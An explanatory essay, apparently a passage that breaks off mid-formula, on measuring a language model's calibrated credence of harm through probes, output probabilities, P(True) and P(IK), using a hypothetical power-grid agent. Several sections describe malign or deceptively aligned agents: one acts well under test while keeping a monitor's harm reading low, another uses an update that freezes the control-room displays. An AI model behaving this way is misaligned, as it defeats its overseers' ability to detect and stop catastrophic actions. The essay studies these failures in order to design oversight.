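# Reading calibrated probabilities of harm from language-model internals

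## What would it take to read a probability of harm from inside a model?

Large language models are neural networks that predict text. Companies also run them as agents that write and run code, send messages or change the settings of a machine. Under some proposals for keeping such agents safe, an agent must not take an action that it considers too likely to end in catastrophe. Applying that rule requires a number for how likely the agent considers a catastrophe. Researchers have looked for such numbers in the probabilities that a model gives to its words, in its answers to questions about its own confidence, and in the activity inside the network.

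Suppose an electricity company uses an agent to maintain the controllers in its substations. The agent has prepared a firmware update and is about to push it to every controller at once. Before the update goes out, the company would like to know the agent's credence in the proposition "this will cause a wide blackout". A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1.

### A rule about what the model knows

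The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, defines a behaviour as catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world. Its paper *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explains that ordinary training cannot guarantee this because it improves average performance, and a model that performs very well on average can still push a single update that brings down the power grid. The common remedy is adversarial training, in which a red team searches for inputs that produce catastrophic behaviour and developers train the model until those inputs no longer do so. However, there are too many possible inputs to search thoroughly, and a capable model may recognise a test and behave well until it ends.

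Safety researchers who want a worst-case guarantee, one that covers every situation, have therefore narrowed what they try to guarantee by separating benign failures from malign ones. In a benign failure, the system performs badly because it doesn't know how to handle a situation. In a malign failure, it remains competent but pursues a goal that its developers did not intend. The maintenance agent fails benignly if it misreads a wiring diagram and overloads a line. It fails malignly if it works out that the update will cut the power and pushes the update because a blackout serves a goal it acquired in training.

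Benign failures can also do great damage, but the guarantee leaves them out for a practical reason. No guarantee can cover everything a system might not know, but a system that causes harm on purpose has to use its intelligence to do so, and overseers can look for that. The Alignment Research Center adds that catastrophic actions are too complex for a system to take by chance, so a model that sometimes chooses them will take them far more often than one that never does. That argument is weaker for power grids, because a careless update might well bring one down.

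The never-knowingly-catastrophic standard turns the narrower aim into a rule that a model must never take an action if its credence that the action will lead to catastrophe is above a set threshold. The rule does not exactly match the malign cases. An agent that expects a blackout but pushes the update anyway because a manager told it to breaks the rule without having a hidden goal, while an agent with a harmful goal complies if its credence in catastrophe stays below the threshold.

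Proposals for automatic guardrails already contain a threshold of this kind. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a "Scientist AI", a predictive system that would estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action leads to harm and raise a warning when the estimate crosses a limit. In simulations for *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), an agent chose repeatedly among options that could kill it, over 10,000 episodes. A guardrail given the true probability of harm for each option kept deaths near zero when the limit was low enough, but the agent died often when the limit was 0.1. Small risks add up over many actions. If the electricity company sets its threshold at 0.001 and the agent takes 1,000 independent actions that each carry exactly that risk, the chance of at least one blackout is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

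Someone also has to decide how many households must lose power, and for how long, for a blackout to count as wide. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a mathematical treatment of a guardrail for predictions, leaves people to define the harmful event and set the acceptable risk. The guardrail is triggered by the increase in the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), relative to abstaining. If the chance of a blackout is 0.001 without the firmware update and 0.01 with it, the log-odds rise by about 2.3. Comparing against abstaining keeps the agent from being blamed for a storm that is likely to cut the power anyway. One difficulty is that abstaining can also be risky, since the old firmware may have a security hole.

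These guardrails require an estimate of how likely the harm is, which a separate predictor can supply. The never-knowingly standard depends on the probability that the acting model itself assigns to the harm, which is much harder to check.

### Where a number can come from

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, give a step-by-step account of how a model arrives at its probabilities. The software first splits the input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. An embedding layer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of blocks, and each block computes a new vector for every token that takes more of the surrounding text into account. After the last block, a final layer produces one score, or logit, for every token in the model's vocabulary. The network converts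 the logits z into probabilities that sum to 1:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the question is whether the update will cause a wide blackout, and only the tokens "Yes" and "No" have appreciable probability. If "Yes" has a logit of 1 and "No" a logit of 4, the output probability of "Yes" is about 0.05. To write text, the software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the input and runs the network again.

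The vector that a block produces at one token position is a hidden state. A model with 36 blocks that reads a plan of 1,000 tokens computes 36,000 of them, and any of them may carry information that never reaches the output. A probe is a small classifier that takes hidden states as its input. In the simplest form it multiplies each number in a hidden state h by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

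r = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

To train a probe, researchers collect hidden states from many examples, label each example and adjust w and b until r predicts the labels, leaving the model itself unchanged. For the maintenance agent, a probe would naturally use the hidden state at the last token of the plan, before the agent sends the command. Researchers can also pool hidden states from many positions. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of doing this in a model that forecasts news events: a plain average over the tokens, an average with learned weights, and a summary of how the activations vary together. They tested all 36 layers. Their labels recorded whether the model's forecast came true, so theirs is a correctness probe, which predicts whether the model's own answer is right. A probe for harm would need different labels.

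Other methods require no access to hidden states. The company can ask the agent for a percentage, ask it the question 100 times and count how often it answers "yes", or present the proposition followed by "True or False?" and take the output probability of "True". That probability is primarily a prediction about text. Keeling and Street treat all three methods as attempts to measure a credence, and they see no guarantee that any of them succeeds.

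### Scoring a number against outcomes

How well a set of probabilities fits the facts depends on its calibration and discrimination. Probabilities are calibrated when they match frequencies, so about 70% of the claims given a 70% probability are true. Discrimination is how well a score ranks true claims above false ones, whatever its scale.

The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the first. It sorts the predictions into bins, takes the gap in each bin between the average stated probability, conf(b), and the observed frequency, acc(b), and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of predictions n_b in each bin:

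ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each stated probability pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier = (1/N) · Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Sarfati and colleagues explain it as a bet. Someone draws one case where the event happened and one where it did not, and bets that the first has the higher score. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

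The following invented table shows how a reading can do well on one measure and poorly on another. The company has records of ten earlier updates, four of which caused a local outage. Reading A contains estimates that an engineer might get from a reasonable probe. Reading B is reading A divided by ten. Reading C gives every update the base rate, which is the share of all updates that caused an outage.

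| Update | Reading A | Reading B | Reading C | Local outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.40 | no |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.40 | no |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.40 | no |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.40 | yes |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.040 | 0.40 | no |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0.065 | 0.40 | no |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.070 | 0.40 | yes |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.080 | 0.40 | no |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.40 | yes |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.40 | yes |
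| ECE (two bins, split at 0.5) | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.00 | |
| Brier score | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.24 | |
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 | |

For reading A, the five estimates below 0.5 average 0.2, and one of those five updates caused an outage, so the gap in that bin is zero. The five estimates above 0.5 average 0.8, but three of those five updates caused an outage, so the gap is 0.2. Each bin holds half of the predictions, which gives an ECE of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. For AUROC, pairing each of the 4 updates that caused an outage with each of the 6 that didn't gives 24 pairs, and reading A gives the update that caused an outage the higher estimate in 20 of them.

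Reading B has the same AUROC as reading A because dividing by ten doesn't change the order of the updates, but its values can't be used as probabilities. If the company blocks every update with a reading above 0.1, it blocks eight updates using reading A, including all four that caused an outage, and none using reading B. Reading C has a perfect ECE but gives every update the same value, so the company would block all ten. A reading can rank updates well or be calibrated on average and still lead to bad decisions at the threshold.

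### Matching the world and matching the model

All three measures compare a number with what happened. A number is faithful if it matches what the model believes, which can be true whether or not it matches what happened.

Suppose 2% of firmware updates of this type cause a widespread blackout, and a reading returns 0.02 for every such update. The reading is calibrated across these updates because it matches the long-run frequency. But the agent has read the code of this particular update, found a fault that will trip the controllers together, and has a credence of 0.9 in a blackout. The reading is still 0.02, so it doesn't reflect the agent's credence in this case.

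Suppose an agent with an outdated map of the grid gives a credence of 0.0005 to a blackout for each update in a group, when 5% of those updates in fact cause one. A perfectly faithful reading returns 0.0005 each time, which is badly calibrated. Because the readings are below the company's threshold of 0.001, the updates go ahead, and sooner or later one causes a blackout. The agent has still met the never-knowingly standard because it didn't know the real risk, so the standard needs faithfulness first. A company that wants to prevent blackouts also needs calibration, which would help with the agent's ignorance.

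Researchers who train models to state their confidence know that a model's stated probabilities can be calibrated without reflecting its own confidence. Keeling and Street distinguish measuring a model's credences from merely eliciting calibrated probabilities, and they cite earlier work warning that a model could be calibrated because it imitates a calibrated person.

Other work tries to measure faithfulness directly by comparing how decisive a model's sentences sound, D, with an estimate of the model's internal confidence, C. Each sentence is scored as 1 − |D − C|. According to *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026), an average of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0.5 is the baseline when wording and confidence are unrelated. A problem with this method is that nobody can observe C independently.

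In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) estimated C in three ways for the same written reasoning. The first combines token probabilities with a filter computed from hidden states and carries confidence forward from step to step. The second depends on how sharply the output probabilities concentrate on a few tokens. For the third, they resampled each selected step ten times and counted how many of the new versions agreed with the original.

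The estimates disagreed about which model was more confident. Averaged over five sets of problems, the estimate that used hidden states was 0.73 for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 0.81 for QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model. Resampling gave the same order, at 0.68 and 0.76, but the estimate from token probabilities reversed it, at 0.77 and 0.69. This may be partly because the scales are conventions. The token-based score has no natural upper limit, so the researchers divided it by 8 and clipped the result to the range from 0 to 1, and a different divisor would have given a different "confidence" for the same computation.

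In the same experiment, the DeepSeek model answered 6% of a set of very hard expert questions correctly. The decisiveness of its wording averaged 0.68, and the three internal estimates lay between 0.65 and 0.73. These confidence scores are averages over steps of reasoning, not credences in the final answers, so they can be compared with accuracy only loosely. Still, the result illustrates that a model's expressed and internal confidence can be close to each other while both are far from its accuracy.

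### Four conditions for certification

Certifying a model under the never-knowingly standard means showing, with a known error rate, that its credence in catastrophe is below the threshold for every action it takes. Let c be the model's credence that an action will cause a wide blackout, r the reading of c, and τ the threshold. Suppose tests have established that r is at most ε below c, except in a fraction δ of cases. The company can then block every action with r above τ − ε. Apart from the exceptions, any action that passes has c ≤ r + ε ≤ τ. The expected number of exceptions grows with the number of actions.

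The argument is simple, but it requires a very accurate reading. With τ at 0.001, the margin ε must be smaller than 0.001. A reading that can fall short by 0.01 would force the company to block everything. The argument also assumes that r and c concern the same proposition, that c exists, and that the tests still apply on the day of the update. Four conditions follow.

The number must be the probability that the action will cause harm. The probability that the agent's answer is correct does not qualify, nor does a score for whether the text it is reading mentions harm. A subtler mistake is to read a prediction of how things will look instead of what will happen. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras will show, and plans that tamper with the cameras so that the picture looks fine whatever happens. The model in some sense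 has information about the tampering that its predictions of the camera images do not reveal. Similarly, an update could freeze the control room's displays at normal voltage. The probability that the operators will see a blackout would then be correctly low even as the grid failed.

The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate how often a model behaves catastrophically over a whole distribution of inputs. This probability concerns catastrophe, but it is still the wrong one, because an outside observer can estimate it without knowing what the model expects on any single occasion. For example, an agent may have a one-in-a-million chance of ever pushing a ruinous update, yet be certain of the result when it does.

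The number must be the model's own credence, or degree of belief. Keeling and Street describe the usual philosophical view that credences are real mental states which, together with an agent's desires, explain its behaviour. They find it plausible that language models have credences, but consider the evidence so far inconclusive. Even if models do have them, current techniques may fail to track them. Engineers have records of which updates caused outages, but not of what the agent believed at the time, so none of the measures in the table above can test whether the number is the agent's credence. A probe trained on outcomes may pick up anything in the hidden states that predicts them, even if the agent's decisions don't depend on it.

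The reading must be well calibrated near the threshold. AUROC cannot detect an error there, as reading B showed, and ECE can hide one. If 20 actions out of 10,000 lie close to the threshold and the reading is wrong by 0.5 on each, they add only 0.001 to the ECE. A reading that is too high blocks some useful updates, but one that is too low allows an action that the rule exists to stop. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* therefore sets the guardrail's trigger conservatively, to leave room for estimation error. Deciding how much room to leave requires evidence about very small probabilities, which takes either a great many cases or a method that does not need them.

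Finally, the reading must stay accurate in new cases, including those where training or the model's aims work against it. A probe fitted to last year's controllers may fail on this year's, as any statistical model may fail on new data. A worse problem can arise if developers penalise the agent whenever the reading is high. The agent may learn to avoid dangerous updates, or its hidden states may change so that the same credence no longer produces a high reading, and the company would see low readings either way. An agent with harmful aims also has a reason to keep the reading low. The Alignment Research Center describes such an agent as "deceptively aligned", meaning that it behaves well while it suspects a test and waits for an occasion when harm would be real. A reading that works only on honest agents would miss the malign failures that the standard was meant to prevent.

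## Do output probabilities and self-evaluations match how often a model is right?

The electricity company could get output probabilities from its agent with almost no extra computation, because the software already computes them for every token. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, often have well-calibrated output probabilities because of how developers score their predictions during training.

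### How predicting text leads to calibration

In training, the network predicts each token of a passage from the tokens before it. Its penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that follows. This penalty, called the log loss or cross-entropy, is zero if p was 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average penalty.

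Suppose that sentences of a certain kind continue with "yes" 60% of the time and with "no" otherwise. A model that gives "yes" the probability p has an expected loss of

L(p) = −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p)

A loss is proper if its expected value is lowest when the prediction equals the true probability. Log loss is proper. For example, if the true probability of "yes" is 0.6, the expected log loss is 0.673 for a prediction of 0.6, compared with 0.693 for 0.5 and 0.696 for 0.7. The squared error in the Brier score is also proper. Counting correct guesses is not, because a model could give "yes" any probability above 0.5 without changing its score.

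Minimizing a proper loss does not guarantee calibration on its own. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample that uses logistic regression, the same S-shaped formula as a simple probe. Two classes are equally common, and a variable x is spread evenly between −3 and 1 in the first class and between −1 and 3 in the second. The true probability of the second class is 0 when x is below −1, 0.5 when x is between −1 and 1, and 1 when x is above 1. A smooth S-shaped curve cannot follow those steps, and the one with the lowest log loss is badly miscalibrated.

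Błasiok and colleagues also prove that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no remapping of its outputs would lower its expected loss. If a model is right in only 60% of the cases where it gives 0.7, a rule that turns 0.7 into 0.6 would lower its loss by about 0.023 per case. Logistic regression cannot implement such a rule, but a large network could with a few more layers, so training has probably found it already. The loss in this argument must be the loss on new data. Earlier image classifiers nearly memorized small datasets, so their training loss was a poor guide to their loss on new images, and they were often overconfident. Language models train on so much text that their training loss and their loss on new text are nearly the same.

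A short derivation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) applies the same idea to whole passages. Let A be the set of passages to which the model gives more than some fixed probability. The model generates passages in A with probability p̂(A), and the training text contains them with frequency p(A). Now multiply the model's probability for every passage in A by a factor s and rescale so that everything still sums to 1. At s = 1, the slope of the log loss with respect to s is

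dL/ds = p̂(A) − p(A)

If the two differ, a small change in s lowers the loss, so training can still easily improve the model. Agreement between the two is a weak form of calibration. Testing for it is like checking a weather forecaster's average only over the days when the forecast was above a certain level.

### Facts that the text does not settle

The argument ties a model's probabilities to frequencies in text. Matching those frequencies is enough to make the model both calibrated and accurate on a fact that the text often repeats, such as Einstein's birthday. If the text never gives a person's birthday, a model can be calibrated by giving each date a probability of about 1/365, but almost every date it then generates will be wrong.

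Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on such errors for facts that follow no pattern. A calibrated base model's error rate on these facts is at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating the total probability of unseen items from the share of items seen only once.

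No training text can contain the outcome of the maintenance agent's firmware update, because the update hasn't happened. Unlike a birthday, the outcome follows a pattern, so a model that has learned how controllers work can read the code and work out what will happen. But the log loss never penalised the model for a wrong probability on this proposition. How reliable that probability is depends on how well the model generalises, which the theory does not cover.

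### Multiple-choice questions in 2022

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, reports the best-known tests of these ideas. The researchers studied four base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. These models are far weaker than those of 2026, but later work still uses the paper's methods.

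The researchers first gave the models multiple-choice questions from BIG Bench, a large collection of tasks, and from several other sets. Each prompt labelled the possible answers with letters, for example (A) Barack Obama, (B) George Washington and (C) Michael Jackson for the first president of the United States. They read the output probability of each letter. In this format the largest models were well calibrated, even on questions designed to elicit common misconceptions and on logic problems that the models did poorly on. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and improved again when the prompt contained five worked examples. Across the BIG Bench tasks, they found no clear link between a model's accuracy on a task and its calibration.

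The letters matter because each is a single token. Without them, the probability of the right answer is split among "Washington", "George Washington" and every other phrasing. Calibration was worse in BIG Bench's default format, where the model has to write out the whole answer.

The damage was much greater when Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy fell sharply and calibration became much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose this option too rarely, and 20 worked examples did not help. To choose "none of the above", a model has to judge whether each answer is correct, rather than only compare the answers with each other. This failure is relevant to the electricity company because the question of whether an update will cause a blackout also has no rival answers to compare.

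The researchers got better results with a true-or-false format. They presented each multiple-choice question twice, once with the correct answer and once with a randomly chosen wrong one, and asked whether the proposed answer was true. The largest model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. Half of the proposed answers in this test were true, whereas wide blackouts are very rare. The company's threshold of 0.001 is also near 0, where the model was overconfident.

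People outside the labs can't easily tell whether the strongest current models are better calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the technical reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The reports for all nine give results on dozens of benchmarks, but none include calibration results.

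### Calibration over meanings

Most questions people ask a model are not multiple choice. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured calibration for free-form answers by grouping them by meaning. They asked the model each question 50 times, used a second model or a simple text rule to reduce each response to a short answer, and counted the responses in each group. If 35 of the 50 responses mean "Paris", the model's semantic confidence in Paris is 0.7. A model is semantically calibrated if its semantic confidence in its most common answer matches how often that answer is right, for example 70% of the time when the confidence is 0.7.

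This property is surprising in a base model, because training scores tokens, not meanings. The proposed explanation extends the remapping argument. Suppose a model has a semantic confidence of 0.7 on questions it answers correctly 60% of the time. It could lower its log loss by reducing the probability of every phrasing of its most likely answer, say "Paris". But the model produces one token at a time, so it would have to start this correction at the first token, before it has written the answer. It can only do so if the network already represents how likely the finished answer is to mean "Paris". Training should have made the correction where the network can easily compute this probability.

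Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is semantically calibrated exactly when no improvements of this kind remain. They assume that training finds the improvements that are easy to learn, and they support this assumption by proving weaker statements. They tested the predictions in over 650 experiments on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using trivia, difficult factual questions, school mathematics and competition mathematics. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered immediately in a word or a sentence.

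The same base models became underconfident on mathematics when they reasoned step by step before answering. On the school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it made up much less than 100% of the samples. This fits the explanation, because a model cannot predict its answer before it has worked through the problem. In a more direct test, the researchers trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of a model's answers from the question alone. The models whose answer distributions it predicted most accurately were also the best calibrated.

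Two of these findings limit what the electricity company can conclude. Its agent reasons at length before it acts, which is the condition under which calibration failed. Its developers also trained it further to be a useful assistant, which often makes models overconfident. In addition, 50 samples can only give probabilities in steps of 0.02. To reliably tell a probability of 0.001 from zero, the company would need to ask the agent the same question thousands of times.

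Larger models were better calibrated in the 2022 experiments, but Nakkiran and colleagues saw no such trend in base models that answered immediately, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. Chen, Yuan and colleagues had already disputed the trend in *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models* (2023), where they found that confidence kept rising during training whether the predictions were right or wrong. The studies measure different things, so they need not contradict each other. Size may have helped in 2022 partly because the answers were lettered, and small models may be worse at matching each answer to its letter.

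### P(True): asking whether an answer is correct

The true-or-false format also lets a model assess its own free-form answers. Kadavath and colleagues call the result P(True), the probability that a model gives to a particular answer being correct. They obtained it as follows:

1. Ask the model a question and sample an answer at temperature 1, which means drawing tokens from the output probabilities without sharpening or flattening them.
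2. Sample several more answers to the same question, so that there are five in total.
3. Write a new prompt that contains the question, all five answers as "brainstormed ideas", and one of them as the possible answer.
4. Ask whether the possible answer is (A) true or (B) false.
5. Read the output probabilities of the two letters.

Later work usually rescales the two probabilities so that they sum to 1:

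P(True) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

The simplest version skips the second step and shows the model only the answer to be judged. The researchers tried both versions on trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics, programming problems and predicting the missing last word of a story passage. The extra samples helped considerably when answers were short, but less for mathematics and code, where answers are long.

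Even without examples from the task, the largest model's probabilities separated its right and wrong answers quite well, but they were poorly calibrated. On arithmetic, almost all of them were above 0.5. With 20 worked examples from the same task, calibration became reasonably good, while separation improved much less. The examples seem to have taught the model what scale to use for its probabilities.

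Models are worse at judging their own answers than options written by people. A model generates answers that it rates as plausible, so its mistakes are likely to be hard for it to detect. Models of every size were better at judging answers from small models than from large ones. Some good scores are also less impressive than they look, because the smallest models failed nearly every programming problem and could get an excellent Brier score by giving every answer a probability close to zero.

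More recent tests of P(True) are less encouraging. *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) compared OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 with four open-weight models. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1 and the smallest model, Ministral-3-3B, when each judged a single answer of its own.

| Questions | GPT-4.1: share correct | GPT-4.1: AUROC of P(True) | Ministral: share correct | Ministral: AUROC of P(True) |
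|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 65% | 0.71 | 36% | 0.57 |
| Academic subjects | 56% | 0.62 | 35% | 0.67 |
| Medical entrance exams | 42% | 0.64 | 20% | 0.65 |

GPT-4.1 was much more accurate, but on two of the three sets it was no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Kapikiran and colleagues conclude that the quality of self-evaluation doesn't depend on a model's size. Alternatively, GPT-4.1 may be better at judging answers, but its own mistakes may be more plausible and so harder to detect. They call their measure "calibration", but it is an AUROC, which measures only discrimination.

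They also found that, when a model chose among several of its own answers, taking into account the probability it gave to "none of the above" improved the AUROC in 11 of 12 comparisons. This is compatible with the bias that Kadavath and colleagues observed, because a model that gives this option too little probability on every question can still give it more where the answers are bad.

P(True) performed even worse on questions about tables of data. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), its AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.61 for three models, close to guessing. Google's Gemini, one of the three, scored 0.51 with P(True) but 0.81 when it stated its confidence. Information about whether its answers were right was evidently available to the model, but the true-or-false question didn't elicit it.

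### P(IK): predicting whether a model knows

A model might also be able to predict whether it will answer a question correctly before it answers. Kadavath and colleagues trained their models to predict the probability of a correct answer, called P(IK) for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the fraction that were right as the target, so a question with 20 right answers had a target of about 0.67. They then added a new output, called a head, which reads the hidden state at the last token of the question, and trained it on these targets with the log loss. Unlike training a probe, this training also changed the rest of the model.

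The largest model's P(IK) was very well calibrated on new trivia questions. The researchers then tested the model on other tasks and compared it with a version also trained on arithmetic, story completion and Python programming. The school mathematics problems were new to both versions.

| Task | Trained on trivia: AUROC | Trained on trivia: Brier | Trained on four tasks: AUROC | Trained on four tasks: Brier |
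|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| School mathematics | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.12 |

The head trained on trivia ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its Brier score of 0.19 was not much better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 0.5. On story completion it gave low probabilities to everything and scored far worse than 0.25. It was mostly underconfident on new tasks. Training on more tasks made it overconfident on the school mathematics problems instead, so it is hard to predict whether a head will be overconfident or underconfident on a new task.

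P(IK) responded sensibly to new information. For a question about which state founded a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included an encyclopedia article with the answer. For mathematics problems, correct hints raised it. Misleading hints also raised it, but by less.

P(IK) might measure how hard a question is in general rather than whether this particular model can answer it. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) heads on two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, that had learned from different text, and compared their scores on trivia questions that only one of the models answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.46 on the 650 questions that only A got right and 0.41 on the 826 that only B got right. Model B's averages were 0.41 and 0.48 on the same two sets. P(IK) therefore did reflect some information specific to each model, but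 the difference was only 5 to 7 percentage points.

In a second test, they trained both models to predict whether A would answer a question correctly, and then to predict the same for B. Both models had an AUROC of 0.86 when predicting A's correctness. For B's correctness, B had an AUROC of 0.87 and A had 0.85.

Later experiments on larger models found even less self-knowledge of this kind. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers were correct. Neither had an advantage on its own answers. When the models could see the answers, Qwen predicted the correctness of both models' answers better than Llama did.

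The same pattern appears when researchers ask models how they would behave. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) measured how often models did things such as give in to pressure or misuse a tool, and asked the models to predict those rates. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items, but it was 0.28 when they were asked about "capable AI agents in general" rather than themselves.

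*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. A model's explanation of its own answer helped other models predict its behaviour more than an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer. Part of this advantage may come from the model's access to its own written reasoning, but models that don't reason before answering also showed it. It may be easier for a model to explain a decision it has already made than to predict one.

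These comparisons bear on whether self-evaluation could measure the agent's own credence. If a different model reads the same plan and gives the same probability of a blackout, the number may reflect only the plan. But agreement doesn't prove this, since two engineers who read the same plan may also form the same credence. The comparison is more informative when the two models have different information, and in those cases the evidence for self-knowledge is weak.

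### Asking the maintenance agent about a blackout

P(IK) can't tell the company whether the update will cause a wide blackout, because it would be equally high for an agent that is sure it will and one that is sure it won't. P(True) can work if the proposed answer is "this update will cause a wide blackout". Using it is then much the same as asking the agent "Will this cause a wide blackout, yes or no?" and reading the output probability of "Yes".

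That probability depends on which tokens the company counts. Suppose the agent gives 0.001 to "Yes", 0.049 to "No", and most of the remaining 0.95 to words that might begin a longer reply, such as "The" or "Based". Rescaling the first two to sum to 1 makes the yes-probability 0.02, although together they had only 0.05 of the total probability. If the company also counts a lower-case "yes" with a probability of 0.001, the result almost doubles to 0.039. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that such choices affect measured confidence even on simple multiple-choice questions.

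The agent may also favour one label over the other whatever the question is, as the 2022 models did with "none of the above". As a simple illustration, suppose the bias adds a constant b to the log-odds of the agent's credence c:

ln(p(Yes) / p(No)) = ln(c / (1 − c)) + b

With b = 1, a credence of 0.0005 gives a reading of 0.0014, so the company blocks an update that is below its threshold of 0.001. With b = −1, a credence of 0.002 gives a reading of 0.0007, so the company allows an update that is above the threshold. The company could also ask the opposite question, whether the grid will avoid a wide blackout. If the bias is the same for both questions, subtracting the second log-odds from the first and halving the result removes b. The bias may differ, though, because the two questions use different words.

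The wording around the question also affects the probability a model gives. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that models trained to follow instructions are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when a user supplies it. The agent might therefore give the same plan different probabilities depending on whether it is called "your plan" or "the contractor's plan". Worked examples, which greatly improved calibration in 2022, are also hard to choose. Twenty examples drawn at random from past updates would almost certainly include no blackouts, while ten with a blackout and ten without would suggest that half of all updates cause one.

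The hardest influence to remove is what people would write. Suppose that 100 out of a million grid updates cause a wide blackout, and that engineers write about all 100 of those but only one in a thousand of the harmless updates, or about 1,000. About 9% of the updates they write about caused a blackout (100 out of 1,100), although the true rate is 0.01%. A model perfectly calibrated on this text would overestimate the blackout rate by a factor of around 900.

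The probability of harm can also be too low. People who fill out a form to request approval for an update nearly always write that the risk is low, because they wouldn't submit it otherwise. If the prompt looks like such a form, "No" is a good prediction of the next word even when the update is dangerous. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not distinguish the truth from what humans say. The two usually match in trivia, but they may differ for the agent, which could find a fault in the firmware that every engineer has missed and still correctly predict that an engineer would write "No".

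## What does preference fine-tuning do to these probabilities?

The best-known evidence is a pair of graphs in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On part of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects, OpenAI compared GPT-4's output probabilities for the letters A to D with how often each letter was right. The expected calibration error was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after post-training, the further training that turned the base model into an assistant.

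OpenAI found that the two versions of GPT-4 did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams it tried, and that the assistant was much better at avoiding common misconceptions. But the assistant's probabilities no longer matched its accuracy. OpenAI published almost no details of the training, so we can't tell from the graphs which part of it caused the mismatch. Later reports on OpenAI's and its competitors' models did not repeat the comparison, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, and most of the evidence since then comes from much smaller open models.

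### From predicting text to earning a reward

Post-training usually begins with instruction tuning. Developers collect requests with good replies and train the model to predict the replies, using the same log loss as for the base model. Preference fine-tuning comes next. People, or another model, compare two replies to the same request, and developers train a reward model to give the chosen reply y_c a higher score than the rejected reply y_r. The reward model's loss for each pair is

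−ln σ(r(y_c) − r(y_r)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

The developers then adjust the language model, often with the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm, so that its replies earn high scores. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model.

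A model trained only to maximise the score may drift into odd text that the reward model happens to like. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a given prompt, training looks for the probabilities π(y) that maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

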